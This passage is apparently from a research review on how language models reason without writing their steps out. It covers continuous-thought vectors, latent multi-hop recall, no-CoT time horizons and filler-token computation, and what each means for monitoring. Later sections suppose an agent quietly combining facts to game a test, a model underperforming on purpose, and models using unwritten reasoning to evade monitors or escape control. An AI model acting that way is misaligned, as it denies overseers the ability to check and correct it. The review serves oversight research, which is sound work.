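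Experiments suggest that these models use very little of each vector's capacity, because accuracy improves when they get more vectors per step. If one vector did the work of thousands of tokens, one per step should be enough. When Chen and colleagues gave the model two vectors per step instead of one, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 39.1%. When they replaced every written token with its own vector, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but did not exceed it. With a larger model, Fan and colleagues measured 49.7% accuracy with one position per step, 67.5% with five and 70.0% with 25. Both experiments used vectors trained to imitate text, so they show what current training achieves, not how much a vector could hold. Chen and colleagues also trained a decoder to recover the written steps from the vectors. Its errors grew along the chain because each vector carries over mistakes from the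 one before.

### Whether the vectors do the reasoning

In Coconut's own tests on ProsQA, a model with nothing in place of the deleted steps scored 95.5%, almost as high as Coconut. That model seems to have learned from the staged training to solve these problems without any vectors, so Coconut's high score doesn't by itself show that it reasons with them.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested this on four methods. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, because training hardly constrains the intermediate vectors, and SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised. They first cut the number of continuous thoughts to zero. On ProsQA, accuracy barely changed for any method except CoLaR, which fell to about 50%, the score for guessing. On GSM8K, CODI kept around 30% with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters.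 Shen and colleagues got 30.9% with the same kind of model trained to answer immediately, so the network can probably reach about 30% in one forward pass, with the vectors accounting for the other 25 points or so of CODI's usual accuracy.

In a second test, Cui and colleagues left the thoughts in place and added random noise much larger than the vectors themselves. These are the accuracies for the Llama model:

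| Method | GSM8K | with noise | ProsQA | with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

They take the last row as a sign that models rely much more heavily on written reasoning. That comparison is doubtful because ProsQA offers two choices, so a model that had lost its reasoning and guessed would still get about half right. A score of 0.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from producing a proper answer. The differences among the other four rows are more informative and match the results with zero thoughts.

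Two other papers support this difference between tasks. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) removed the thoughts from four Coconut models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point. The final answer already dominated the first vector, as if the model had found it in a single pass and then copied it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the thoughts cut Coconut's arithmetic score with GPT-2 from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Neither method's ProsQA score changed much.

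Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may use its continuous thoughts even if it can manage without them. They tested this with activation patching, running the model on a different question and copying in vectors from the original run to see which ones brought back the original answer. On ProsQA, the vectors from the thoughts had almost no effect. On arithmetic, copying in all the thoughts together restored more of the original behaviour than copying in the question's vectors, for both Coconut and CODI. Models therefore do use continuous thoughts on some tasks, to varying degrees.

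Later work gives less support to the claim about parallel paths. Aswal and colleagues reproduced the search-like pattern in a model that used fixed pause tokens, so feeding vectors back cannot be the cause. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) offers a likely explanation for the original evidence. Coconut's training includes many examples in which text follows a few thoughts, so a model forced to continue in words will produce plausible next steps whether or not it needed them to reach the answer.

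Cui and colleagues did find variety on arithmetic, using a version of Coconut retrained to handle such mixtures. They sampled 100 continuations after the first thought and got about 19 different next steps on average, compared with fewer than 4 after a written step. At least one of the 100 final answers was right for 82% of problems, against 62% with text. But the most common answer was right 44% of the time with either method, and the number of different final answers fell as the model produced more thoughts, which would not be expected if it were doing a full breadth-first search. The variety may simply come from a vector that specifies the next step imprecisely.

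The best evidence for parallel reasoning paths comes from tiny models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its vectors represented the correct next step and the alternatives at the same time. Models pretrained on ordinary text seem to have learned to settle on one token, and later training did not change that.

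Stronger supervision makes a model depend more on its vectors and keeps them closer to steps a person could recognise, but makes them less varied. Its effect on accuracy is mixed. SIM-CoT matched CODI on arithmetic while relying more on its vectors, whereas CoLaR relied on them most and was the least accurate. The LOTUS results suggest that readability and accuracy can go together, since LOTUS's output layer recovers the correct written token about 71% of the time. As long as developers train continuous thoughts to match text, an overseer should not assume that more capable ones must be less readable.

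### Model size and the difficulty of training

Most of this evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use, and early methods got worse as models grew. Fan and colleagues compared written reasoning with CODI plus SIM-CoT on GSM8K. The two were level on GPT-2, but CODI plus SIM-CoT was 2.3 points behind at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 behind at 3 billion. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut beat answering immediately by 5.7 points on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but by only 1.4 on one with 8 billion. They suspect that the switch from words to vectors is harder for larger models, which have had far more training on language. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both Coconut and CODI on a 4-billion-parameter model. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026), Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues report that, at 1.5 and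 3 billion parameters, their method raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right.

The chains are also short. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives their usual length as around 10 continuous thoughts, while a frontier model may write many thousands of tokens on a hard task.

Soft Thinking, which has been studied in larger models, feeds back a weighted blend of candidate tokens and needs no extra training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined it in QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One token nearly always dominated the blend, and replacing the blend with that token hardly changed the model's internal vectors (their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). This supports Google DeepMind's view that such blends are readable, at least in a model not trained to exploit them.

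Progress has been slow partly because training has to run in sequence. When a model trains on a written solution of 1,000 tokens, every correct token is available beforehand, so it can train on all of them in one forward pass. But it can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it. Coconut needs n + 1 passes to train with n thoughts, so 1,000 thoughts would take 1,001 passes, and the correction signal would have to travel back through all of them. Long chains are also unstable. Hao and colleagues saw the loss jump when they used three thoughts per step instead of two, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) cites similar failures as a reason to keep the chains compressed.

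LOTUS avoids the long sequence by refining all its positions together, which made its thinking phase 2.5 times faster than written reasoning. However, this also fixes the amount of sequential work the model does. Adding a seventh loop at run time brought no gain over the six used in training, so an operator could not expect better answers to harder problems by giving the model more time.

The other obstacle is that nobody has a record of the right vectors, whereas people have written millions of worked solutions. *AURAL* says the intermediate states "have no natural targets". Designers therefore derive targets from text, but Chen and colleagues suspect that a model that imitates written reasoning cannot do much better than that reasoning. Reinforcement learning offers a way round this because it rewards results. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention one such method that performs about as well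 as written reasoning on standard mathematics tests. If it also worked on large models, developers would have less reason to keep the vectors close to text, and overseers would lose the closeness that makes LOTUS fairly easy to read.

### What an operator loses

*The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), contrasts text, which people can read and check directly, with vectors whose individual numbers have no plain meaning. The operator of a model with continuous thoughts would still see the model's commands, messages and answer, but not private remarks like those that revealed the agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack.

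The answer alone doesn't show whether the hidden steps mattered, but an operator can find out by removing the vectors and measuring how much accuracy drops. The operator has to repeat this test for each kind of task, since the same design used its vectors for arithmetic but not for logic. If accuracy holds up, the method has probably moved into a single forward pass, where it is no easier to see. A drop in accuracy shows that the vectors carried something, but the operator still has to find out what.

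A model's failures are harder to predict when its reasoning is hidden, because models with the same score can fail on different problems. In one ProsQA example, the model that wrote its reasoning reached a dead end and invented a link between two categories to escape. Someone reading that trace could expect more errors of this kind on problems with many dead ends. Coconut answered the same question correctly when it used continuous thoughts for the first two steps, but a reader could see only the later steps. The model may have found the hidden steps by following the links, or it may have picked up a regularity in how the puzzles were built, in which case it would fail on puzzles without that regularity. To find out which, the operator would have to guess the regularity and build new puzzles without it.

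Some designs keep part of the text. *LaTER* (2026) lets a model explore in vectors first and then write out a solution that checks the result. It reports 80.0% on the AIME 2025 school mathematics competition, 10 points more than written reasoning alone, with a third fewer tokens. An operator could follow the argument for the final solution but would not see which other approaches the model had tried or why it dropped them.

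## Measuring what a model works out inside one forward pass

Most commercial models still choose a token after every forward pass, so they have to complete any step they leave out of the text within the layers of a single pass. To measure how much a model can work out in one pass, researchers have it answer immediately, without written reasoning. They call this a no-CoT test. The best-studied version uses two-hop questions, in which the model has to find one fact and use it to look up another.

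### How a model recalls two facts in a row

To complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to find that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother is Lula. Researchers call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity because he is the result of the first lookup and the starting point of the second. A model that writes out its reasoning would include his name in the text, but the name never appears in a no-CoT test, so researchers have to look for it in the model's internal vectors.

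In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 prompts. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" predicted "Stevie", and compared it with the same prompt about "Thriller", which Michael Jackson sang. In the later layers, switching to the prompt that described the bridge entity (here, Stevie Wonder) strengthened this prediction in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

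The researchers tested the second lookup by artificially strengthening the bridge entity in the vector and checking whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is moderate evidence on average, but results varied widely between kinds of question. For up to 23% of the 52 kinds, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first lookup but not at the second.

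In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why the second lookup fails. They studied six models with 32 to 80 layers, and read each vector by copying it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. This can reveal a name several layers before the logit lens does. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The final answer first appeared around layer 17, at the last word of the prompt. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information moving from the first position to the second, mostly in the middle layers.

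A model stores facts in the weights of particular layers, and a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. Suppose a model stores the name of Stevie Wonder's mother only in layers 5 to 12, but doesn't identify Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, until layer 15. The weights contain both facts, but the pass has already left the layers needed for the second lookup. The timing in Llama 3 8B fits this account, since the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 when the answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. Only four of the six models showed such a delay, and in one of those four it was tiny.

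Better evidence comes from a form of activation patching that Biran and colleagues call back-patching. For questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both parts separately, they saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. The model could then use its early layers a second time, with the bridge entity already identified. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

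That count is generous because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair was enough. Some of the repairs may therefore be due to luck. The count still suggests that many failures happen because the model runs out of layers, not because it lacks the knowledge. It is unclear how generally lookups follow the order of the layers, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looks for a different mechanism to explain the cases in which they may not.

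### Running the test

A two-hop score means little by itself, because a model can fail because it doesn't know one of the facts, or succeed without combining them. Testers therefore first ask the model about each fact separately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) keeps a two-hop question only if the model has correctly answered a separate question about each of its component facts.

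The tester then has to prevent written reasoning, usually by turning off the model's reasoning setting and telling it to reply with only the answer. The reply should contain no working, and the developer's interface should show that no hidden reasoning tokens were used. If the model reasons in text anyway, the score does not measure what it can work out in a single pass.

Memorised pairs are harder to deal with. A model may complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" with "Yoko Ono" without identifying the performer as John Lennon, because it has read her name next to the song's title so often. Biran and colleagues therefore ask for "The spouse of Imagine", and drop the question if the model still answers Yoko Ono. They also ask for "The spouse of the performer", to catch answers the model could guess because the person is famous.

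In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude any question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. One example question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer from a training document that mentions both her and the United States, even if the document doesn't mention 1984. Outsiders rarely have a developer's full training text, so they can only approximate this check.

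Finally, the tester compares the score with what the model would get if it always combined the facts it knows:

expected score = share of first facts known × share of second facts known

A model that knows each kind of fact 90% of the time should score 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% on two-hop questions if it always combines the facts it knows. If it scores 40%, it combines them in about 0.40 / 0.81 = 49% of cases.

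The multiplication assumes that a model's accuracy on one fact is unrelated to its accuracy on the other. In practice, models are more accurate about famous people, so a model that gets one fact in a question right is more likely to get the other right. The share of questions for which it gets both right could be anything from 80% to 90%, so it is better to check both facts for each question. Lucky guesses also inflate the result. If the model guesses correctly 5% of the time when it fails to combine the facts, correcting for this lowers the estimate from 49% to about 45%.

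### When models fail to combine facts

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts, so that no text from earlier training links the question to its answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They also trained the models on the two-hop questions for 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, to give the models a chance to learn the skill, and tested them on the other 243.

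The four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could combine them in writing. Without writing, they did no better than chance.

Biran and colleagues' account suggests the model might have stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. If that were the only obstacle, and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance and the score should be at least 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones. The model still failed, and it also failed when they trained it to represent the bridge entity internally.

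The same model had some success when both facts appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. The shared-document result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions Russ and then Showing.

The most convincing result comes from pairing an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked a question about that language without naming it. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so a model that always combined them would score about 64%. Llama scored roughly 20%, which means it combined the facts it could recall a little under a third of the time. Because no document mentioned the fictional person together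 with the answer, and the score was clearly above chance, the model must have combined facts in at least some cases.

Someone who ran only the first experiment might conclude that models cannot do this, and that reading a model's written reasoning is therefore very reliable. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest an answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training. With longer training, it began to answer them even when the first fact had appeared only by itself. When the second fact had appeared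 only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

By layer 5, this model had found the bridge entity, and the problem was in the upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to take a vector that represents a person and look up something about that person, as a two-hop question requires. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a linear formula to predict the final vector from the one at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts and much worse for two-hop questions, which indicates that the upper layers had more to compute for those questions.

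This may also explain the results with Scala. Ordinary text probably gives a model plenty of practice at using facts about well-known things as a second step, but nothing in its training used Hay's birthplace that way.

Zhang and colleagues then made the lower four and upper four layers share the same weights, so that the model ran one set of layers twice. The second lookup could now use the weights that had learned the facts, and the model answered every type of test question reliably. A looped transformer like this does automatically what Biran and colleagues did by hand with back-patching. The model was tiny, but Zhang and colleagues report that the method also works with more modern designs and real language.

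### How many steps current models manage

Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off and reported the most detail on DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. These three correctly answered 37% to 64% of the questions that required combining two recalled facts. The questions used only facts that the models had already recalled correctly, so a model that always combined them would have scored 100%. On chains of four or more facts, the three models scored at most 12%.

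The three models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts, even when those facts used invented names and were mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. All three then correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi still got 81% with four facts and 29% with six. But supplying facts does not always help. When the prompt listed the connections between 50 to 60 points, the models nearly always named a neighbour of a given point correctly, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. That task has many possible paths, and the model has to rule out points that it could reach in one step.

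Models that researchers train themselves often do worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with a prompt that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those other three was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time, and no model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat that. Evidently, the transformer design alone does not give a model this skill, even when the facts are in the prompt.

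Accuracy also depends on the kind of second step. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models for the last letter of a name they first had to recall, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. DeepSeek V3 got 61% right, Kimi K2 69% and Qwen 3 480B 43%. When the models had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 got 21% right and Kimi K2 27%. Last letters are easier to guess than sums, so part of the difference may be luck.

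Ryan Greenblatt tested closed models on three-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues report that in his tests, Gemini 3 Pro got 18% right when it answered immediately and 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

GPT-6 Astra appears to go considerably further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, many of them newly made up, and ran each at least 20 times. Four of the prompts form a series. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to a capital city's airport. The prompts differ in how they identify the city:

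| City in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birthplace" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five steps when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but it may have skipped a step in some cases. The study is informal and has no error bars, and 20 attempts at one question show only how reliably a model answers that question.

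Subramani favours looping as the explanation, which would give Astra several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This is plausible because reusing early layers repaired two-hop failures in both the back-patching and the shared-weight experiments. If so, a looped model could chain more facts than an unlooped model with the same opaque depth, although looping usually adds less ability than new layers do.

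But Astra also differs from Sol in its training, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that practice with the right kind of question matters too. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability, which it links to this ability, to greater capability rather than recurrent depth. Subramani objects that greater intelligence doesn't explain how a model fits more lookups into one pass. Better training could be part of the explanation, but settling this would require comparing the same model trained with and without loops, which nobody outside OpenAI can do.

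### Human time as a measure, and the trend

Questions about facts test only a small part of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. For a broader measure, researchers estimate how long a person takes to do each of many tasks and have the model answer each one immediately. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. They call the task length at which the curve reaches 50% the model's no-CoT time horizon.

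*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, published in September 2026, applies this to Astra with 37 benchmarks from its authors' earlier study. They roughly estimate a time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier study's estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. On competition mathematics alone, Astra answered 77% of the problems correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and had a time horizon of about 24 minutes (17 to 41). The post also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which was based only on mathematics.

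The overall estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the set has few long tasks, so there is little evidence of how long a task must be before Astra starts to fail. The curve fitted to the real results for short answers gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The authors then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

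A commenter asked what evidence justified a step that changed the answer so much. One of the authors replied that Astra fails many short puzzles, and that nobody would expect it to do tasks lasting days without writing anything. That is a reasonable argument for adding imaginary benchmarks, but it does not determine how many to add. If their tasks start at two hours, adding one gives a median estimate of 1.1 hours, and adding 20 gives 16 minutes. When the authors instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's success barely varied, they got about 9 minutes.

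Differences between tasks add to the uncertainty. On the 16 benchmarks that still give a usable figure for Astra, the time horizon ranges from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for monitoring another model's actions. Half of these horizons are under three minutes. The estimate falls to about 1.3 minutes if the model has to be right 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Subramani describes the previous trend as a doubling about once a year. Based on results up to April 2026, the time-horizon post predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If 15 to 40 minutes is right for Astra, its time horizon is 5 to 13 times as long as GPT-5.5's. That is between two and four doublings, which would have taken two to four years at the old pace.

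Much of that apparent jump could be error, because the range for GPT-5.5, 50 seconds to 62 minutes, includes the whole range for Astra. Astra also received a different prompt, which helped it answer without reasoning in text, and was sampled once per question instead of eight times. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of improvement. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37.

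It is much harder to predict how fast the ability will grow, because one model isn't enough to tell whether looping or better training caused most of the gain. If looping did, the next model may improve little unless its developer adds more loops. If better training did, the faster pace could continue without any change that would appear in an architecture disclosure.

### Which methods fit in one pass

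Accuracy on individual tasks tells an operator more than a single time horizon. These are some of the scores from the comparison of Astra and GPT-5.5, with both models answering at once:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic in words | 84% | 97% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
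| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a puzzle like sudoku with sums | 3% | 15% |

A model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning when it only has to recognise a familiar problem, recall one or two facts, or follow a short chain already in the prompt. In a test of such chains, Astra made no errors on up to ten lookups, twice as many steps as it manages when it has to recall rare facts. It is still weak on puzzles that require it to try a possibility, check it against many others and backtrack. Some calculations, such as many rounds of repeated squaring, need more sequential steps than the model's depth allows, however skilled it is.

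How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to these differences. Subramani points out that Astra fails questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes, well below Astra's estimated time horizon. A competition problem may take a person 20 minutes mainly because they have to find the right approach, which a trained model may recognise immediately. The number of steps that depend on one another is probably a better guide to whether a method will show up in the text.

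Most of the facts relevant to an agent's task are likely to be in its context, where models combine facts best. Suppose an agent reads in one file that a test checks only whether a report exists, and in another that it has permission to create the report by hand. It could combine the two facts and send a command to create the report without writing why. The operator would see the command but would have to infer that the agent was taking a shortcut.

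It is unclear how much harm a model could do with such short steps. Subramani guesses that a model needs up to about three steps to underperform on purpose in a simple way, and many more to escape its developer's control. One commenter on the time-horizon post argued that even four minutes is long enough for a person to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking ways to explore the option. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning or evading good monitors, if the companies are competent.

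The disagreement is partly about whether short pieces of unwritten reasoning can add up over a long run. An agent can do one at every token, but an ordinary model can't join them into a chain longer than its opaque depth without putting an intermediate result into a token.

### How the test can understate ability

A low no-CoT score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, partly because scores depend on how the prompt is worded. The prompt change that helped Astra might also have raised earlier models' scores, in which case part of Astra's lead comes from better testing. Adding meaningless tokens before the answer can also raise scores, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

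The choice of questions matters at least as much. Balesni and colleagues warn that trivia may not represent the reasoning that matters for oversight well, such as finding a flaw in a test to exploit. The facts needed for that may be in the prompt, or the model may know them unusually well, so a model that combines recalled facts only half the time could still combine two lines of its instructions almost every time. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing agents on whole tasks while another model monitors the text, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

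A model might also underperform deliberately. Its wrong answers would look the same as real failures, and a no-CoT test leaves no written reasoning that might reveal the difference. To check for this, a tester can try several prompts, add solved examples, and briefly train a copy of the model on similar questions with correct answers. If the copy's score on new questions jumps after very little training, the original probably had the ability already. If the score stays low, the training may have been too weak, as it was for the models that never learned to find the birthplace of Russ's wife.

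## Testing whether meaningless tokens carry computation

Some models score higher on a test without chain of thought when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. The row is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint about the answer. The usual explanation is that the network does useful computation at the extra positions, which a tester can check.

### Why dots can help

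Suppose a 100-layer model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. If it must answer immediately, it has only the last few positions of the prompt to recall 74 and 6 and add them. Putting 50 dots before the answer adds 50 positions with 100 vectors each, or 5,000 vectors. The model can then recall tungsten's number at one dot and carbon's at another, and read both at the position where it produces the answer.

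The dots still add no sequential steps. When the tester supplies them, the model processes them in the same forward pass as the question.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, express this limit in terms of complexity theory. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. The circuits can get wider as the input grows, but their size can grow only polynomially. Their gates can count, for example to check whether most of their inputs are on. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve problems outside this class. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper, so the transformer is still limited to TC0.

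A transformer can solve problems outside TC0 if it writes out enough reasoning. Theorists believe one such problem is tracking a ball under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

Dots probably let a model solve more problems within TC0. Some of these problems require checking whether any combination of k items from a list meets a condition. A list of n items has up to nᵏ combinations, and with nᵏ dots a model could check each one at a separate dot.

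### From no effect to large gains

The first experiments found no benefit from meaningless tokens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with "..." tokens on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The replacements had many different lengths, up to that of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any set and fell slightly on some. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) reported similar results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

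Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why written reasoning helps. But their questions gave little chance of detecting an effect from filler tokens, because written reasoning itself changed accuracy by less than five points on seven of the eight question sets. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, it added about 15 points.

Pfau and colleagues chose a problem that filler tokens should help a model solve. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A four-layer model with 34 million parameters could add a different pair of strings at each filler dot, then look for a third string that completes the sum. To answer, it would then only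 have to check for a match at any of the dots.

With dots, this model got 100% right on lists of 12 strings. A model trained to answer at once got 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. But the model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples listed the sums of all the pairs, which a network can compute in parallel. A model trained only on dots did no better than one without them. Training on ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which each result determines what to calculate next, didn't help either. Most reasoning that people write down works this way, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the day were unlikely to benefit from filler.

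Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found large gains in newer models without giving them any such training. One of his three-hop questions asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Pushkin died. The model must recall that Pushkin died at 37, that the 37th state was Nebraska, and that Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. The filler was a count from 1 to 300:

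| Model | Questions | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three-hop | 5% | 7% |

The Gemini results are somewhat less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged reasoning in the prompt and counted any reply that came back with it as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that unreported reasoning greatly inflated the scores. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for unreported reasoning, and raising that limit hardly changed the results.

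It is surprising that filler helps with three-hop questions, since the model has to retrieve the three facts one after another. Presumably the model already had enough layers for three lookups, and the extra positions made the lookups more reliable. On four-hop questions, every model he tested scored at or near chance, as one would expect if the number of layers had become the limit.

### What models compute at the dots

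In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues used open models, mainly DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which let them look inside the models. They set four kinds of problem. Two were the sums of atomic numbers and the questions about letters in recalled names. The third added a single recalled fact to a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, using only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked for them separately. The fourth was a system of equations with invented variable names, in which the model had to compute every intermediate value from the prompt. Each prompt included five solved examples with the same filler.

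| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

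These scores come from filler settings that worked well, so they may slightly overstate the effect. The gains also aren't universal, since Qwen 3 480B improved by four points on the letter questions but not at all on addition.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled numbers or letters also helped DeepSeek with the one-fact sums, but by about 10 points less. Filler before the question had no effect, which fits the idea that the model uses filler positions after the question to work on it. Accuracy rose with filler length and then levelled off, and the gains began to shrink at very long lengths. On the one-fact sums, DeepSeek scored about 72% with anything from 100 to 500 filler tokens.

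Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, also improved with filler, including filler it wrote itself. On the system of equations, it got 29% right without filler, 39% when it wrote 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts that followed the required format, so some of the difference could come from which attempts were excluded.

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention, which determines how much each position reads from the others. Without filler dots, the answer position in DeepSeek directed up to 16% of its attention to the question. With them, that share fell to 3–4%, and the answer position read from the dots instead, while the dots read from the question. When a question required adding two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and their total in the last layers just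 before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

They used activation patching to check that these vectors affect the answer. They took two questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the vectors at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions, and in 13% of cases it became the model's output. On sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was visible had 93% of the effect of copying all 53, and the other 41 positions had very little effect.

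### Reading the dots without knowing the answer

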